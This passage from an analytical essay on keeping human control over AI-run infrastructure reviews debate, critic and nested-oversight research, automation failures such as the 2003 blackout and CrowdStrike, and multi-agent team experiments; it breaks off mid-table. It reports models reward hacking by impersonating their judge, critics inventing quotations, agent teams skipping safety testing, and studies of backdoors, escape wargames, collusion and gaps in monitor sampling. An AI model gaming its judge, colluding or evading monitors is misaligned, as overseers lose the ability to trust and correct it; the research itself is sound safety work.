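However, the judges may have benefited mainly from learning facts about a story they couldn't read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on nine tasks, most of which hid nothing from the judge. Debate still beat a single adviser, but on tasks with no hidden information it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. On tasks with a hidden article, judges did best when they were given the article to read.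 This favours giving power grid operators their own instruments before giving them a pair of debating AIs.

When a single adviser in the same experiments chose which answer to defend, weak judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. More encouragingly, adding an opponent made the judges much better at noticing when the adviser was wrong, though somewhat less likely to believe it when it was right. This is probably a good trade-off for infrastructure, since rejecting a sound berthing plan usually does less harm than approving a dangerous one.

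*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest test with people. It involved 507 participants and ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no access to hidden evidence, then debated a more specific question. The share of people who chose the right one of two statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not help. This is good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but 42% of the judges were still wrong, which is only slightly better than guessing at random.

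Groups of people did better, with a weighted vote raising their accuracy from 46% to 65%. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Carro and colleagues also found that debate did not consistently help single AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that might be due to chance.

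Very weak judges may do better if the two AIs cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step, and the weakest judge did 6.3% better with this than with debate. Stronger judges did about 3% worse, perhaps because they could learn from the conflict itself. Cooperation also removes debate's main safeguard, since two copies of a misaligned AI might easily agree on a falsehood.

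### A critic for every answer

A simpler method has one AI produce an answer and another look for faults in it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find faults in computer code. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then trained CriticGPT on people's ratings of its comments. CriticGPT caught more of the hidden bugs than other contractors who reviewed the code, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around fifty minutes on each task. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 63% of cases.

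CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, because they understood the code well enough to delete many of its mistakes. A harbour master who received forty objections to a superintelligence's schedule might not understand the schedule well enough to tell which objections were wrong.

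Judges who can't evaluate criticism may get nothing from it, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found with newer models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They gave AI judges programming problems and logic puzzles, each with a stronger model's answer. Adding a critic raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

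Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but the two conditions seem sensible. A superintelligent critic would easily meet the first, since it would be better than its overseer at finding faults. The second would become harder to meet as the critic improved, because an operator would have to check objections that only a superintelligence could have thought of. Some objections would still be easy to check, such as a claim that the plan uses the wrong transformer rating.

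A model trained to convince a judge may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve maths problems using only the verdicts of a weaker model. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the trained model's solutions included text that impersonated the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse.

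The researchers then trained a critic alongside the model, and the decline largely stopped. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Limiting the decline matters more than raising the peak, because without known answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

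The researchers also had to limit the critic's reviews to at most 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every time because long reviews swayed the judge. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will by default lead players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them, and they add that a length limit may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. Both findings come from work on mathematics, and false arguments may be harder to expose on questions with no clear right answer.

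### How success falls as the gap grows

Each of these experiments tests only a few gaps between judge and system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's chances change with the capability gap, which is how far the system exceeds its overseer at the task in question. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", the overseer, and a "Houdini", a system trying to defeat it. They rated both on the Elo scale from chess, on which the Guard's chance of winning is

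p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the two players' ratings. With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

Each AI model received a Guard rating and a Houdini rating in every game, based on its results against the other models. Engels and colleagues compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. They expect skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise steadily with general ability, and level off once there is nothing more to learn. Two superintelligences would still draw at noughts and crosses. The researchers fitted a line to the rising part for each role and used the lines to estimate how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability:

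| Game | What the Houdini does | What the Guard does | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among villagers and eliminates them | Works out which player is the killer and votes it out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer | Judges which answer is correct | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a malicious function in a working program | Inspects the program for hidden behaviour | 10.0% |
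| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company | Plays the monitor trying to prevent it | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the others partly because a judge who guesses at random would score 50%. The slopes of the lines are more informative. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did, so better overseers would help. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, though their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

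The percentages are rough extrapolations from the fitted lines, not results observed in matches. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis did not win significantly more than half their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10% depends heavily on the lines staying straight. The researchers also told the models to be deceptive, and role-playing an escape is very different from attempting one. But a gap of 400 points is probably small compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligence, since it means only that leaderboard users would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

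### A chain of overseers

To oversee a much more capable system, people might start with one only slightly more capable than themselves. Once they trusted it, that system would oversee a slightly more capable one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and their estimates for the 400-point gap already allow for intermediate overseers where these would help.

The chain succeeds only if every link does. If each of five links succeeds 95% of the time and the failures are independent, the chain succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten such links, it would succeed about 60% of the time. For the five-link chain to succeed 95% of the time, each link would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

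Shorter steps are easier, though, so adding links can still be worthwhile. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, and both skills rise point for point with general ability. A Guard facing a Houdini 800 points above it in general ability is then 400 points behind in the game and wins 9% of the time. Adding one intermediate system creates two evenly matched links, and the chain succeeds 25% of the time. With four links, each succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain 33%. With eight, each succeeds 85% of the time but the whole chain only 27%. If the Guard had no built-in advantage, splitting the task would not help, because the direct attempt would succeed 1% of the time and two links slightly less often.

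In their chess experiments, Burns and colleagues used a chain of models in which each taught the next larger one. This recovered much more of the performance gap than having the smallest model teach the largest directly. In preliminary tests, chains helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences.

The 77% figure also assumes that failures are independent, which they probably would not be. Overseers from the same company, trained on similar data, may share a blind spot. If it affects either all the links or none, the chain could succeed 95% of the time, as often as a single link, but no later overseer would notice what an earlier one had missed. Errors could also accumulate. The second system might be slightly too willing to cut costs and approve a third with more of the same fault, making each link weaker than the last. In the worst case, one overseer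 is already misaligned and deliberately approves a successor that shares its aims. Earlier successes would then be very weak evidence that the remaining links will hold.

### What the laboratories use

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) wrote in October that there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such scalable oversight protocols in production. This claim is one sentence in a literature review, not a survey finding, and laboratories publish little about how they train their models, so some may use these methods without saying so. OpenAI's work on CriticGPT came fairly close to production use, since the critic found hundreds of errors in real ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless.

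The laboratories rely on AI to check AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says staff have "really no choice" but to have one copy of a model read another's output. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI's work may overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too difficult for experts to understand. They propose that the people responsible explain selected work to independent auditors without AI help, and that development of that work be paused if they can't explain it. These audits would test whether people still understand what they approve, which none of the experiments with debaters and critics measured.

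### Whether there would be only one try

All this evidence comes from systems that people could switch off if the experiment went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first real test of any method comes once an AI is capable of taking control, when its overseers can no longer correct their mistakes. A method that has worked only on weaker systems would then have to work the first time. Engels and colleagues, who are trying to make oversight measurable, also write that "we may only get one chance" with the first superhuman systems.

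Optimists answer that capability grows in steps, and that people can test each step before taking the next. They would never have to trust a method that had worked only on a chatbot to work on a superintelligence, because many systems would come in between. OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds rest on the same idea.

The five-link chain helps show where the two sides disagree. Suppose each link succeeds 95% of the time, and people notice four out of five failures early enough to undo them and try again. Each link then ends well about 99% of the time, which raises the chain's success rate from 77% to 95%. If nobody can undo a failure at the last link, as the pessimists argue, the rate drops to 91%. The pessimists would also deny that the last link succeeds 95% of the time, because every measurement behind that number comes from systems that had no chance of taking over. If the last link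 succeeded 50% of the time and its failures couldn't be undone, the chain would succeed 48% of the time.

The size of the steps between successive systems also matters. MIRI points out that within a year, AI went from never beating the worst professional Go players to never losing to the best. A laboratory that produced a new system every few months could have passed through the whole human range in two or three steps. The comparison is limited because Go programmers had no reason to stop and test their program halfway, whereas AI developers could save and examine intermediate versions. However, each pause would give competitors time to catch up.

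The chance of losing control also depends on how often people have to run the risk. Engels and colleagues calculate a "control half-life" for a world in which oversight has to succeed repeatedly and any failure is permanent. If a company built a new superintelligence every year, using a chain of oversight that succeeded 77% of the time, people would have an even chance of losing control within about 2.7 years.

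In infrastructure, the optimists can take one more kind of step, because a region can gradually increase what an AI controls as well as how capable it is. The grid AI could run one substation for a year, then a district, and engineers could repair the damage from a mistake at either stage. But a failure can become irrecoverable even if the AI becomes no more capable. If the region closes its manual control rooms after five good years, the same mistake by the same AI could leave people without power for weeks, and nobody could have predicted the difference by testing the model.

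## The record of human control over automated infrastructure

By the time a region decides to close its manual control rooms, its operators will probably have been losing the ability to use them for years. Psychologists have studied this decline since automation spread through chemical plants and cockpits. Investigators have also reconstructed several failures of automated grids, markets and computer networks, often to the minute. None of these systems came close to superintelligence, so they were easier to control than the kind of system pessimists have in mind.

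### Why operators lose the ability to take over

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can worsen the problems with its human operators. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks. These usually include taking over when something goes wrong.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level in a few smooth actions, while a novice makes the output swing around the target. Someone who has only watched the controls for years may have become a novice again, and will have to take over when something is already wrong and the plant needs more skill than usual. Such an operator also doesn't know what the process has been doing recently. Operators who ran plants by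 hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an alarm leaves no time for that. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

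The most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement that wasn't good enough to make the decisions should be good enough to reject them. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Experiments on scalable oversight test ways to make that task possible.

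Bainbridge's remedies are practical:

- Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is out of the question.
- Automatic systems should fail obviously. A controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too large to correct.
- If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even at some cost in efficiency.
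- Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If nobody can provide one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators have to learn general strategies as well as set responses. Training may also have to cost the most for very reliable systems, where it seems least necessary, because their operators get almost no practice on the job. Bainbridge knew of one plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present, which would have kept the operators in practice.

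*Ironies of Automation* argues from earlier studies and contains no new experiment. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of its argument by giving people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules. When the program failed, people with a poor grasp of the situation took longer to decide for themselves. People who had kept more control beforehand tended to have a better grasp. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely explanation was that people working with more automation had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

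Endsley and David Kaber followed this up with thirty people and a more complex control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). While the automation worked, people performed best when the computer carried out the chosen actions. After it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. This is a problem for plans in which engineers only approve a grid AI's decisions, because they may lose the ability to carry out those decisions themselves.

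### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by having 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
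|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right. A good commercial system would make fewer mistakes than this one, which might make its users even less inclined to check. Radiologists can also do the task in the experiment without help, whereas operators checking a superintelligence would often have no answer of their own to compare with the machine's.

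In their review and framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out that explaining an AI's output does not guarantee that people understand it or intervene reliably. They add that employers may reward staff for accepting outputs quickly, and that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases.

### Six failures against the clock

To prevent damage, people have to notice a fault, understand it well enough to choose a response, and carry out the response before time runs out:

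time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time available

The alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed at 14:14 on August 14, 2003, leaving people almost two hours to act before the blackout. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the final report by NERC, which set reliability standards for the North American grid, found that the computer support staff did not know that anything was wrong for 40 minutes. They then restarted the servers without testing the alarms. The operators suspected nothing for more than 90 minutes, although scores of routine alarms would have printed in that time on a typical day. Bainbridge had raised this problem twenty years earlier, when she asked who would notice that an alarm system had stopped working.

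Transmission lines began to fail at 15:05 because trees had grown too close to them. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, FirstEnergy and its neighbours began to realise the danger at around 15:46. By then the only remedy was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load. Nobody tried this, and it may already have been too late to work. At 16:06 the loss of another line set off a cascade that, according to Shepard (2003) in *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*, left 50 million people without power.

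The regional coordinator, MISO, provided a second layer of oversight, but its main analysis tool was also out of action. An analyst had turned off the tool's automatic trigger to fix a problem, forgot to turn it back on, and went to lunch. Colleagues found the mistake at about 14:40, but the tool then failed again because it had the wrong status for a line in another area. It was back in full operation two minutes before the cascade.

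The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025 left operators far less time. In the half hour before it, operators in Spain and France damped two episodes of oscillation, in which power swings back and forth across the grid, by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. These measures also raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the official report, describes voltages rising at many points from 12:32:00. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by investigators appointed by the association of European grid operators, gives the rest of the sequence. At 12:32:57 high voltage disconnected 355 MW of generation near Granada. By 12:33:18 the three largest groups of disconnections came to 2,010 MW, and a second later Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe.

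The operators had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage by absorbing the reactive power that pushes it up. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the oscillations were pulling the voltage down. They had to reconnect it manually, and the blackout had spread across the whole peninsula before they could finish.

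Automatic defences started and worked as designed. They cut off customers to stop the frequency from falling, but high voltage was causing the disconnections, and the defences could not interrupt that. The proof about the coastal region's grid had the same weakness, since it was valid for a different danger from the one that occurred. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the official finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept the Iberian grid synchronised.

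Markets can fail even faster. In the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report, the two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the start to an automated program selling 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the level of a share index. High-speed trading programs then began trading the contracts with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange's software halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

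The pause covered only the futures market. Individual shares kept falling elsewhere, and over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, but grid operators have no equivalent remedy.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had no such pause on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and an obsolete function on that server began sending orders without stopping. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives the SEC's totals as more than four million orders in 45 minutes and losses of more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had set these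 up as alerts or acted on them. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse.

In December 2015 an attack cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. Restoring the companies' automation took much longer, and a US government alert two months later reported that they were still operating under constraints.

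On July 19, 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike says it withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed and could not start properly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* puts their number at 8.5 million and the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more. Technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time, often in person, and it took CrowdStrike's customers about six days to get 97% of them working again.

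| Failure | Time to notice | Time to understand | Time to act | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Over 90 minutes to suspect the alarms | About 92 minutes to begin to see the danger | Nobody cut the demand | 112 minutes from alarm failure to cascade |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Immediate, by software | Official explanation after almost five months | A five-second pause, by software | Seconds |
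| Knight Capital, 2012 | Staff overlooked warnings before trading opened | Staff misdiagnosed the fault | 45 minutes | None without loss |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Immediate | Soon enough to send out crews | Up to about six hours, by hand | None before the outage |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Under 78 minutes | Under 78 minutes | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, days to repair the computers | None once a computer had crashed |
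| Iberia, 2025 | Operators were already managing the voltage | Final official report after almost 11 months | Operators ran out of time to switch reactors | 79 seconds from the voltage rise to loss of step |

Nobody stepped in quickly enough to prevent the damage in any of the six cases. The sample is biased, because nobody commissions an inquiry into a disturbance that operators have dealt with, such as the Iberian oscillations. FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 had 85 times as long to respond as Spain's but did less, because for most of that time they didn't know they had a problem.

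### What made recovery possible

The futures exchange's pause worked although nobody understood the crash, because its designers only had to decide in advance how far a price could move before trading should stop. This is probably the most encouraging fact in the record for anyone hoping to control a system too fast or too complicated to follow. Knight had no equivalent, such as a limit that stopped all orders once the firm's losses or holdings passed a set amount. The method's weakness, as Spain's automatic defences show, is that designers have to choose the right quantity to watch.

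As part of its response to operators being too slow, the Iberian panel recommended automating the switching of shunt reactors. This seems right for a failure that lasts 79 seconds, and Bainbridge would have agreed, but it also leaves operators with less to do on ordinary days.

Several of the failures did less damage because parts of the system could be separated from the rest. Spain's links to France disconnected automatically, and the rest of Europe kept its power. heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* lists this among the things that worked well. CrowdStrike's update, by contrast, went out to customers everywhere at once. If the company had sent it to a small group first, the same mistake would have crashed far fewer computers.

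Variety among suppliers had a similar effect. The faulty file was for Windows, so computers running other operating systems kept working, as did Windows machines with a different company's security software. If the coastal region's port, payment network and grid all ran on AI from one developer because it was the cheapest option, a flaw in that AI could disable all three at once.

Ukraine recovered because its equipment could still be worked by hand and its crews knew how to do it. Spain's experience was more mixed. Restarting a dead grid, called a black start, requires power stations that can start without outside electricity. Power Magazine reports that attempts to build up supply this way failed in several areas, including Galicia and Andalusia, which had to wait for power from their neighbours. Some of the designated stations had trouble starting, and the phones failed at distribution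 companies and generators. Modern Power Systems reports that almost half of Spain's demand had been restored by 10 p.m. The transmission network was fully restored by about 4 a.m.

The panel recommended realistic black-start tests and joint restoration training at least every three years, along with a day's worth of communications independent of the public network. An untested fallback may not work, and an operator may find this out only during a blackout.

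### What the record says about smarter systems

Optimists can take a fair amount of comfort from these cases. Trading programs in 2010 were already too fast for anyone to follow, and a simple rule stopped them. Europe's grid lost a whole peninsula without collapsing. People restored 8.5 million computers, and every power cut in the table was over within days. In each case people regained control by relying on limits, spare equipment and time, and did not have to outthink anything. Narayanan and Kapoor, who treat AI as a normal technology, would predict much the same.

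Pessimists reply that none of these systems planned, learned or had aims. FirstEnergy's alarm software was stuck in a loop and was not trying to hide the failure from the operators. The trading programs did not look for a way around the five-second pause. An AI rewarded for completing its orders might learn from experience how large a trade it could make without triggering a pause, even if it was not hostile.

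The outage in Ukraine complicates this reply, because the attackers had aims and workers still defeated them within hours using hand-operated switches. But the attackers were outsiders, and an AI that already ran the grid might have removed those switches years earlier to save money.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites the Knight and CrowdStrike failures against Google DeepMind's argument that a misaligned AI would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause severe harm. In both cases, one bad change passed through ordinary controls into a system with privileged access, and no one was hiding anything. If accidental failures can already happen too fast for people to stop them, an AI with the same access could do great damage by mistake.

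Another reason for caution is that every recovery drew on something outside the failure. Spain imported electricity from France and Morocco, technicians repairing Windows computers could look up instructions on devices that still worked, and investors rescued Knight with new money. An AI that ran nearly all infrastructure in nearly every country would leave much less outside to draw on. The record also could not contain a failure from which nobody recovered, so a run of recoveries is weaker evidence than it appears.

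### Conditions for effective oversight

Research on human oversight in 2026 has shifted its focus from whether a person is present to what that person can do. A recurring view in this research is that overseers need evidence, time, authority and a workable way to intervene.

Gaube and colleagues divide the need for evidence into three requirements: the overseer must have the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. The cases contain a failure of each kind. FirstEnergy's operators did not get their alarms. Knight's staff overlooked the 97 emails they received, and their colleagues later misread the fault and removed the wrong code. Better screens would have helped most at FirstEnergy. At Knight, someone needed to decide beforehand which messages should interrupt staff and what staff should do next.

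When people have no time to step in, they can still act beforehand. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, use the example of an AI agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and reviewing the overall pattern later would catch some mistakes too late. They propose that the leader write down rules, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, then inspect what it did and revise the rules for the next round. The leader still oversees the agent during the work, but only when one of those conditions is met.

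This could suit a port or a grid, where engineers already set limits in advance. Baum and colleagues also classify its failures by whether they occur in specifying the rules, translating them for the machine, the machine's compliance, or the later inspection. Spain's defence plans failed at the specification stage. A superintelligence would make compliance and inspection harder, because people would have to judge from its records whether it had kept to the spirit of rules it understood better than they did.

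Authority over an automated system includes the practical power to intervene. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) say that an overseer must be able to inspect evidence, reject or change a plan, pause the work, revoke the system's access and restore a safe state. They call it "notification rather than control" if the agent asks only after doing something irreversible. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They also count willingness as part of the ability to intervene. In 2003, saving the grid would have required deliberately blacking out part of Cleveland on incomplete information, and operators who expect to be blamed for a false alarm may wait until they are certain.

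An intervention also has to work in the conditions that make it necessary. Gaube and colleagues would judge it by how long it takes, what it costs and what harm it might do. Spain's reactors met these criteria except for speed. For physical equipment, Zhu and Cai want emergency stops that still work when the AI model, the network or the software coordinating them fails, so a stop button on the grid AI's own control screen would not be enough.

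These frameworks are checklists more than proven methods. Gaube and colleagues tried theirs on four uses of AI, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. In a hiring example, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other. That finding is useful, but it doesn't show that organisations using the framework have fewer failures. Zhu and Cai call for experiments that plant an error and measure whether people detect it and how their performance changes when they are tired or supervising several systems at once.

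Zhu and Cai would widen an AI's authority only as far as the evidence supports, and they accept that a more capable system may deserve less authority if its actions are harder to verify. On that principle, the region might let a less capable program switch lines across the whole grid but let a superintelligence only propose plans. The superintelligence's owners would then be paying for abilities they mostly could not use, at least until someone found a way to verify its actions.

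## How networks of AI agents have behaved

A region that would not trust one superintelligence with its grid could divide the work among many narrower systems. Eric Drexler calls this approach comprehensive AI services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Developing new services is also a service, so the collection could eventually become superintelligent at nearly everything.

Drexler's main example of a bounded service is machine translation. A perfect translator would need to know about chemistry, sport and human motives, but it would still only turn one text into another, so broad knowledge does not require broad aims. In the coastal region, one service could forecast demand, a second propose switching plans and a third check those plans for faults. Drexler argues that people could set goals for automated AI research and watch it for danger without slowing it down. He expects extensive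 human involvement in applications that act directly on the world, such as running a grid, and the argument does not extend to them.

Drexler later judged in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that this model of AI development fitted reality quite well, although the technology turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated.

### Whether AIs could restrain one another

The services might cooperate against the people they serve. If the fault-finding service deliberately approved a dangerous plan, dividing the work would achieve nothing. Drexler replies that such collusion is fragile, because one honest critic can expose it. If each critic independently had a 90% chance of keeping quiet about a dangerous plan, ten critics would all keep quiet about 35% of the time, and fifty about 0.5% of the time. Drexler would also make the critics different from one another, give them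 opposed objectives, erase their memories between problems and tell each only what its task requires.

A more pessimistic argument holds that only superintelligent agents could restrain a superintelligent agent. If so, the guards would together be powerful enough to take over, and safety would depend on their not coordinating. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith partly agrees in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*. A superintelligence might use strategies that people could neither foresee nor recognise in progress, so he thinks people would probably need superhuman help to block them. But he thinks many weaker or more specialised AIs might together provide that help without another superintelligent agent, perhaps with some human work, which is close to Drexler's proposal.

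Carlsmith distinguishes trusted overseers from untrusted ones. People can assume that a trusted overseer, such as a person or a very weak AI, is not scheming against them. They can't assume this about an untrusted overseer, such as another copy of the AI they want to oversee. Carlsmith calls relying on untrusted overseers "extremely dicey", because a superintelligence that can invent undetectable ways to take over might also invent undetectable ways to collude.

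Even honest overseers may be too few or too slow. If they check a random 1% of actions and a takeover requires ten actions, they have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of checking none of the ten.

Drexler and Carlsmith disagree mostly about whether people could keep the overseers separate and different enough. Nobody can test that on superintelligences yet, but researchers have begun to study how groups of today's agents behave.

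### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can fail to restrain one another even when they aren't colluding. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, for each of five Claude models. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

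The safety and cost goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445. The budget covered only 14 people, at best half of those with sepsis. The researchers could therefore measure how far each program prioritised safety over cost.

A single agent wrote the whole program, while a team had a manager and eight coders who each wrote one part. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught sepsis 59 percentage points less often than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 points for the remaining two.

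Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it, often because the problem fell outside their assigned part. Developers usually want agents to keep to their assigned part.

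The researchers then tried several ways of organising the team. The table gives estimates across all five models and shows how much of each improvement came from more testing, discovering and fixing.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points, possibly chance | 74% |
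| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work, and the specification seems to have made the coders more cautious about their own parts. Only the combination of a safety lead and a specification worked reliably across models. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. That is discouraging for Drexler's proposal to use AI critics, although these reviewers ran on the same model as the coders, which Drexler would advise against.

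The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the difference. A utility therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on another job. The researchers studied only Claude models and used another Claude model to classify the agents' behaviour, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

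The coastal region could easily have the same problem. The port AI might meet its schedule and the grid AI might meet its frequency target without either checking whether the hospital's supplies had arrived. A safety lead could check, but it would need information about every service and authority over all of them. This would bring back some of the concentrated power that Drexler's design avoids. Letting the lead stop actions but not start them would reduce the danger, though it would still have considerable power if it could stop a port.

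### One agent for everyone, or one each

In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, all the agents worked for the same client. The region's shipping companies, banks and households would more likely have agents of their own, competing for the same berths and electricity. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied this situation in 77 scenarios across four settings. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could send messages:

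| Setting | Measure of success | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
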